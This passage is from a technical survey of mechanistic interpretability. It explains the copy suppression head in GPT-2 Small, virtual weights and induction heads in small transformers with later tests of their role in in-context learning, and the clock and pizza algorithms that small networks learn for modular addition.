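If a hypothetical neuron had an activation of 10 in 10% of cases and 200 in 1%, multiplying activation by frequency would give contributions of 1 and 2. The weak activations would be ten times as common but supply only a third of the output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They have some evidence, since many images labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. Still, 55% is modest for one of the most carefully studied neurons in the field.

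### An attention head that suppresses copying

Curves are easy to draw, but there is no comparable way to draw what an attention head in a language model responds to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, nevertheless explained the main role of one such head across ordinary text. The head is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, and it works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
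2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes to the residual stream in a way that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

Earlier studies had come across L10H7 in narrow tasks, where it seemed to work against the right answer. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that Mary gave some milk to someone, and it must name that person. The answer, "John", is already in the sentence, and other heads copy it to the output. L10H7 lowers the score for "John", but not enough to change the model's top choice. Over ordinary text, however, the same behaviour lowers the model's average prediction error.

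To find out how common the behaviour is, McDougall and colleagues ablated the head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had mattered most, which account for half of its benefit. Copy suppression explained 80% of the sample. They counted a case only if the repeated word was among the ten tokens the model was predicting most strongly before L10H7, among the two that L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. This is again a sample of top examples, and L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so the researchers turned to the weights.

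They asked first what the head writes when it attends to a given token. The answer for every token is in one large matrix:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E is the embedding, W_U is the unembedding, W_OV combines the head's matrices W_O and W_V, and MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer. The researchers include MLP₀ because GPT-2 Small relies on its output more than on the raw embedding to identify a token. Each column of the matrix corresponds to a token the head might attend to, and lists how much attending to that token would raise or lower the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit, so they should be strongly negative if the head suppresses whatever it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

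A second matrix shows where the head attends:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

L10H7 computes its attention scores from the matrix W_QK. Once this matrix is expressed in terms of tokens, each row stands for a token the model is predicting and lists how strongly that prediction draws attention to each possible earlier token. In 95.7% of rows the largest entry is on the diagonal, so predicting "love" draws most attention to an earlier "love". GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, however, so L10H7 might simply match a word to an earlier copy of itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the predicted token with the current one, and the pattern became much weaker.

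Both matrices describe an idealised case in which each position holds information about a single token. On real text, when L10H7 attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time, though often not the most suppressed. The head also tends to suppress related forms, so an earlier "prisons" makes "prison" less likely too.

Copy suppression also partly explains why ablation can mislead. When researchers ablate the heads that copy "John" in the sentence above, L10H7 has less to suppress, so it pushes "John" down less, which offsets part of the damage. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer. They also found heads that fit the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) reports that when a prompt contradicts something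 a model has learned, the heads that favour the fact do so by general copy suppression.

### How much of the head is explained

McDougall and colleagues put the explained share of L10H7's effect at 76.9%. To get this figure, they removed everything from the head's output except what their account covers. They kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. From each contribution they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

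D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i and qᵢ the probability after the change. The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. The explained share is

1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

where D_reduced is the average divergence with the cut-down head and D_ablated the average after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean. If the cut-down head behaved exactly like the original, the share would be 100%. If it were no better than an average, the share would be zero.

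The result depends heavily on what the researchers removed and how they measured the damage.

| What the researchers kept or measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the restriction on what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Only the restriction on which tokens it reads from | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions, average change in prediction error | 82% |
| Both restrictions, average size of that change in either direction | 45% |
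| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for each token | 61% |

The 95.2% is high because that restriction is mild. It keeps the head's actual attention to the remaining tokens, so the researchers didn't have to explain its strength. When they computed the attention from their own account instead, the share dropped to 25%. Something else in the residual stream also influences where L10H7 attends, and they don't know what. They say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses copying or by how much.

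KL divergence also makes the account look more complete than it is. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so if 23.1% of the divergence remains, the typical remaining error is about 48% (√0.231) as large as the head's original effect. This fits fairly well with the 45% in the table, which comes from a measure that doesn't use squares. Many other late heads in GPT-2 Small also score above 50% under the same procedure, although L10H7 scores highest. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses copying is strong, but the claim that this is three quarters of what it does is much less secure.

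The account also explained a larger share, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where ablating L10H7 changed the predictions most. A researcher who looked only at these cases would have overestimated how much the account explains overall.

### Descriptions written by language models

People can't spend months on every neuron of a large model, so researchers have tried using language models to explain them. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. To score the description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, without access to the real ones. The score is essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and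 a useless one about 0.

A good score can hide the same mistake as a set of top examples. For instance, a hypothetical neuron that responds to round objects might have activations of 0, 8, 0 and 4 on the four tokens of "the clock and wheel". The description "clocks" might lead to the predictions 0, 10, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.87 with the activations even though the description misses the wheel. The score also depends on the choice of text, and testing only on strongly activating passages reveals little about the rest of the neuron's range.

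Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. In 2024 the non-profit laboratory Transluce trained a much smaller model to write such descriptions and published them for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Using a smaller model reduces the compute needed, but the descriptions still cover only the inputs that activate a neuron. They leave out the weights that produce the response and how later layers use it, which were the basis for three of the seven tests for curve detectors.

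More recent models can work with weights directly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave Astra tasks that involved reading and writing the weights of small networks. In one task, it had to choose weights for a network with different nonlinear functions so that its outputs matched those of a given ReLU network. Astra passed all 478 tasks in which a program had constructed the weights, even where the program had shuffled and rescaled the neurons to disguise the design. On tasks with trained weights, its average pass rate fell from 100% on the easiest to 84% on the hardest, even though it had seen all the data the answers depended on.

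## How components combine into circuits

In InceptionV1, a researcher can read the connection between a line detector and a curve detector from a grid of weights. A transformer has no such grid between two attention heads, because an early head affects a later one only through the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues showed how to calculate the connections between heads from the weights, and used the method to explain a two-head circuit that continues repeated text.

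### Virtual weights

The method works because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that the stream holds a vector x, that an early neuron adds a vector u to it, and that a later neuron reads the stream by multiplying it with its input weights w. The later neuron receives

w · (x + u) = w · x + w · u

The term w · u is the early neuron's direct contribution, and it is the same whatever else is in the stream. If u = (0.5, 0, 1) and w = (2, 3, 1), the contribution is 2. If w = (2, 3, −1), it is 0, so the early neuron has no direct effect on the later one.

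Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. The virtual weights between two whole layers form the matrix W_I W_O, where W_O holds the output weights of the earlier layer and W_I the input weights of the later one. The two layers can be any distance apart.

An attention head typically uses only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces. Halfway through a 50-layer model, however, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, so their outputs have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up dimensions by adding the negative of what an earlier component wrote. A virtual weight covers only the direct connection between two components, so it would miss a deletion that happens between them.

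### A small transformer as a sum of paths

To apply this to a complete model, Elhage and colleagues trained transformers without MLP layers. The simplest has no attention heads either. It embeds the current token and immediately converts the result into logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and W_E and W_U are again the embedding and unembedding. This model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

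With one layer of attention heads, the logits at position i become

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. As before, A is the share of attention and W_OV combines W_O and W_V. The superscript h marks the head. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. Each head adds another path, so a layer of 12 heads gives 13 paths in all. The paths contribute to the logits separately, and researchers can study them one at a time. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion.

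Two matrices describe each head completely. The OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect on every logit of attending to a given token. The QK matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, determines where the head attends:

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E tⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. W_QK is the product W_Qᵀ W_K. W_Q turns the current position into a "query", and W_K turns each available position into a "key". The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query and key match. The second formula, called softmax, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The two matrices are nearly exact in this one-layer model, but the versions that McDougall and colleagues used for the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small were an approximation.

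A one-layer model can therefore learn patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the next one. After "keep … in" it predicts "mind", and after "keep … at" it predicts "bay". The QK matrix controls how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", but the OV matrix gives "keep" the same effect on the logits in both cases. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote the errors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

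With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these matrices has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ for which Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v, meaning that M only scales v, and reverses it if λ is negative. A positive eigenvalue of the OV matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is a sign of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. However, a head whose OV matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

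### Three ways one head can feed another

In a two-layer model, the heads in the second layer read a stream that already contains the first layer's output. A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head in three ways, depending on which of the second-layer head's inputs it changes.

| Type | What the earlier head changes | Matrix that measures the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query, and so what the later head looks for | W_QKᵀ (later) × W_OV (earlier) |
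| K-composition | The keys, and so which positions match | W_QK (later) × W_OV (earlier) |
| V-composition | The information that the later head moves | W_OV (later) × W_OV (earlier) |

Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition doesn't change this, but the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. For example, if two heads each copy from the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns, and it has its own OV matrix.

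"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured the strength of each connection between heads by dividing the size of the matrix product by the sizes of the two matrices, then subtracting the ratio expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model it studied in detail, most heads hardly interacted. The main exception was K-composition between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and several second-layer heads. The original diagram showed no other connections because of a bug in the code. The corrected diagram shows that two of the second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

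Virtual heads could have mattered together even if each was negligible alone. To check, the researchers ran the model again with its attention patterns held fixed and left out every path through two heads in a row. This barely changed the model's predictions.

### The induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads connected to the previous-token head are induction heads. Suppose that the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. The circuit predicts B as follows:

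1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. At position 2, the stream now holds both B and a mark that means "the token before this one was A". Position 3 gets a similar mark for B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the A at position 4, and compares it with the marks at all positions. The mark at position 2 matches.
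3. The induction head attends to position 2, copies B from there and raises the logit of B.

Step 2 depends on K-composition. If the previous-token head attends only to the token just before, the part of the score that comes from the marks is

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E tⱼ₋₁

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. In the one-layer formula, the last symbol was tⱼ, the token at the position that the head attends to. Here it is tⱼ₋₁, the token before it. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, position 2 receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 3), or about 99% of the attention. A one-layer model can't do this, because a single head scores each position only by the token that is there.

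If the explanation is right, the matrix in the formula above should match each token with itself, and the OV matrix of the induction head should copy. Elhage and colleagues found that both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in every induction head of the model. They had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, which alone wouldn't make the eigenvalues positive. They also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is useless, and the heads attended where the explanation predicted.

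The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a model that adds information about position to the residual stream. An early head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. A later head then uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one and attend there. A researcher couldn't tell the two circuits apart just by seeing the later head attend to B.

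### Where the algebra stops

Path expansion requires the contributions of different paths to add up, but they no longer do after a neuron applies its nonlinear function. If one path contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron's activation is 0. Applying the ReLU to each path separately would give 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Researchers can therefore divide a neuron's input among paths, but there is no unique way to divide its output. They can still read the direct effect of the last MLP layer on the logits from the weights, but in a deep model each MLP layer also changes the input of the next.

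Layer normalisation is a milder problem. It rescales the vector that each layer reads from the stream so that its entries have a standard spread. Most of the operation is fixed and can be merged into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so it varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues treat this factor as a changing weight on every path that passes through it, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

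The third obstacle is the number of paths. At each layer, a path can go through any one of H heads or skip them all, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ paths to the logits. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 23 trillion, even without counting its MLP layers. Most of these paths may be negligible, but the check on the two-layer model shows that this needs testing, since many small effects can add up. The count also treats the attention patterns as fixed. Explaining those patterns requires separately expanding the attention scores of every head.

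### The evidence that induction heads matter

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer the induction heads in models with MLP layers, such as large language models, so they looked for indirect evidence in 34 transformers at many stages of training. They defined an induction head behaviourally, as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

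"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The paper measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats.

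In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed at that level. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which also contains the bump in the loss curve that Olah cites as a link between small circuits and whole models. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show the improvement.

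The changes in the models' predictions were consistent with copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. For example, a model might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other circuits to form at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. They replaced each head's key at position j with a mixture:

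k′ⱼ = α kⱼ + (1 − α) kⱼ₋₁

where kⱼ is the original key and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. The mixture includes information about the previous token, so the head no longer needs an earlier head to supply it. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, though it shows only that induction heads are enough to produce the jump in small models.

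The most direct evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. Ablating most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from copying. If they are right, the measure partly reflects how poorly the model does at ordinary prediction.

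They rated their own evidence as weaker for larger models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rating is lower in the second column because in-context learning may also come from attention heads and MLP layers working together, which makes an ablation harder to interpret. The researchers did no ablations on the large models, which had up to 13 billion weights. A full set takes about 21 times as much compute for a model ten times as large, because there are more heads to ablate and each run takes more compute. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, too few to show convincingly that two changes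 happened together.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in its largest model that copy random tokens and also perform more abstract tasks. One attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists in which each line's label depends on the categories of two words, such as a month and an animal, and gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same categories. These heads could be running the same algorithm on richer features, so that similar tokens match as well as identical ones. But a few chosen examples can't establish how much in-context learning comes from such heads.

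### Later tests

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads explain this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The rival explanation was function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, such as countries paired with the wrong capitals. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from prompts with correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

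Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 tasks, but some induction heads also score fairly high as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads in models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

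This result doesn't refute the earlier ablations, because it depends on the measure. When the measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. The 2022 hypothesis fits repetitive text much better than it fits learning a task from examples.

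Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

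Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. To remove the reward for copying, they trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training text. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its heads reached 80% on a standard test of induction-like attention at any point, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and the abrupt change in training disappeared. When the researchers instead ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, copying barely got worse.

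The altered model could still learn tasks whose answers it couldn't copy. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers came from copying a label that appeared among the examples. When the researchers excluded those labels, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The altered model also still formed function-vector heads. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require many induction heads to appear abruptly, at least in a model of this size. But the experiment did not eliminate induction heads completely, and the main comparison used only one training run of each model.

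*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when a model had a separate module for copying, the rest of the model formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Together with Şahin and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that networks form induction heads largely because copying helps them predict ordinary text.

Even for copying, the heads may be only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablating the strongest induction head in small open models. Removing this head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. Other heads may have compensated for the missing one, but the MLP result suggests that MLP layers, which path expansion leaves out, also contribute to copying.

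*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number and asks for the last. A model that combines the definitions completes "big many wug" as "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example writes "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between.

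The researchers then disabled the five heads that contributed most to the copied answer. This made that answer less likely, but the models still could not construct the right one. Blocking the final position from attending to the ending in the nearest example had a much larger effect, and no set of five heads accounted for most of that effect. The copying in this task is spread over more components than the two-head circuit of the small models, so explaining only the few strongest heads would miss most of it.

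## A small network explained from input to output

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a small transformer from input to output. This transformer has an MLP layer, unlike the two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which was easier to explain because it had none. The paper has become the standard example of explaining a whole network, although later teams have found things in similar networks that the original explanation missed.

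The network's only task is to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Counting restarts from zero at 113, much as hours restart on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has one layer of four attention heads and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can test a claim about the network on all of them. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

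### Addition by rotation

Each number is a separate token, so before training nothing tells the network that 12 is closer to 13 than to 90. Training produces the following procedure:

1. The embedding places the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, and each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
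2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, in line with two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies.

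If every frequency has the same weight, which is only roughly true of the real network, the score of candidate c for modulus p is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, this happens at every frequency.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities in step 2 then give a cosine of about −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97, which is where the number 2 sits on the circle. Steps 3 and 4 give these scores for frequencies 1 and 2:

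| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads the next-best candidate by only 0.38 with one frequency, but by 1.60 with two. The second frequency matters more when there are 113 numbers. A candidate that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

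Step 2 is the hard part for a transformer because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by a share of attention. In two of the four heads, the share given to a varies with the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Multiplying this share by the copied sines and cosines gives the products needed for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads only strengthen the embeddings, so the multiplication for the remaining three frequencies has to happen in the MLP layer.

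### Waves, weights and ablations

The first clue was that attention shares, neuron activations and logits all rose and fell in waves as a and b changed. The embedding was periodic too. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

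The weights gave more direct evidence. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the neurons' combined activity closely matches a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires, and the match accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance. Individually, 433 of the 512 neurons also roughly follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

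Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which would be about 4.7 for a random guess.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
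| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Three of these changes remove what the explanation leaves out and improve the network's performance, so the unexplained part seems to be mostly noise. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

### Progress before the jump

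Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on these unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking and still use modular addition to study it. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies it in a two-layer network.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures to look for signs of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the five frequencies, which measures how well the rotation circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, which measures how well the network can do from memorised answers.

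| Phase | Passes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while restricted loss and test loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training loss and test loss hardly move |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

The circuit formed gradually over thousands of passes while the ordinary measures showed no sign of it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. The rotation circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so weight decay favours it. The jump comes when the network loses the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint didn't grok.

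Both measures rely on the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could compute them during training. Nanda and colleagues got similar curves by taking the highest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies, but this still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come. All five networks had finished memorising by about 1,400 passes, but they reached the later phases at different times.

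### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock algorithm and found a second algorithm in very similar networks. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. Others had constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight, so their heads could not multiply. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with constant attention used the second algorithm, called the pizza algorithm.

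The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the circle like a pizza, and the network has to work out which slice the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values instead of products, which suits ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms give different scores:

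clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with modulus 7 and k = 1, the pairs 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all have the answer 2. The clock gives this answer a score of 1 for all four pairs. The pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, in that order. It does worst on 3 + 6 because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

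The same experiment showed that the network was using the pizza algorithm. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. A second test measured how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses to the two embeddings are the same in the pizza algorithm but generally differ in the clock algorithm. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with constant attention scored 99% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33%.

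Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. As attention grew stronger, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But by their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other networks found solutions that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

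### The MLP layer as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the layer's output by running it on every input, but neither team explained how the layer computes its outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for pizza networks with modulus 59.

The midpoint in the pizza algorithm has the angle w(a + b)/2, but the output needs w(a + b), so the MLP layer has to double the angle. The input to each neuron is a wave with its own offset φᵢ. The weights from the neuron to the logits form another wave, whose offset is almost exactly 2φᵢ. If we set aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons of one frequency together give candidate c the score

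Σᵢ mᵢ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(wc + 2φᵢ)

where mᵢ is the overall strength of neuron i. This has the same form as a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, which is to cut the area into narrow rectangles and add them up. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its width is mᵢ and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread offsets, the sum becomes an integral with an exact solution:

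∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. No neuron doubles an angle on its own, so a researcher who described the neurons one at a time could miss what the layer does.

In the main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. That bound was much looser, at 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. They attribute this gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

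They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. All of these networks had constant attention, so the result doesn't explain the MLP layer of the original network, where attention does some of the multiplying.

### One algorithm or several?

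Most work on modular addition has reverse engineered particular algorithms, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically compared what different networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison and argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm.

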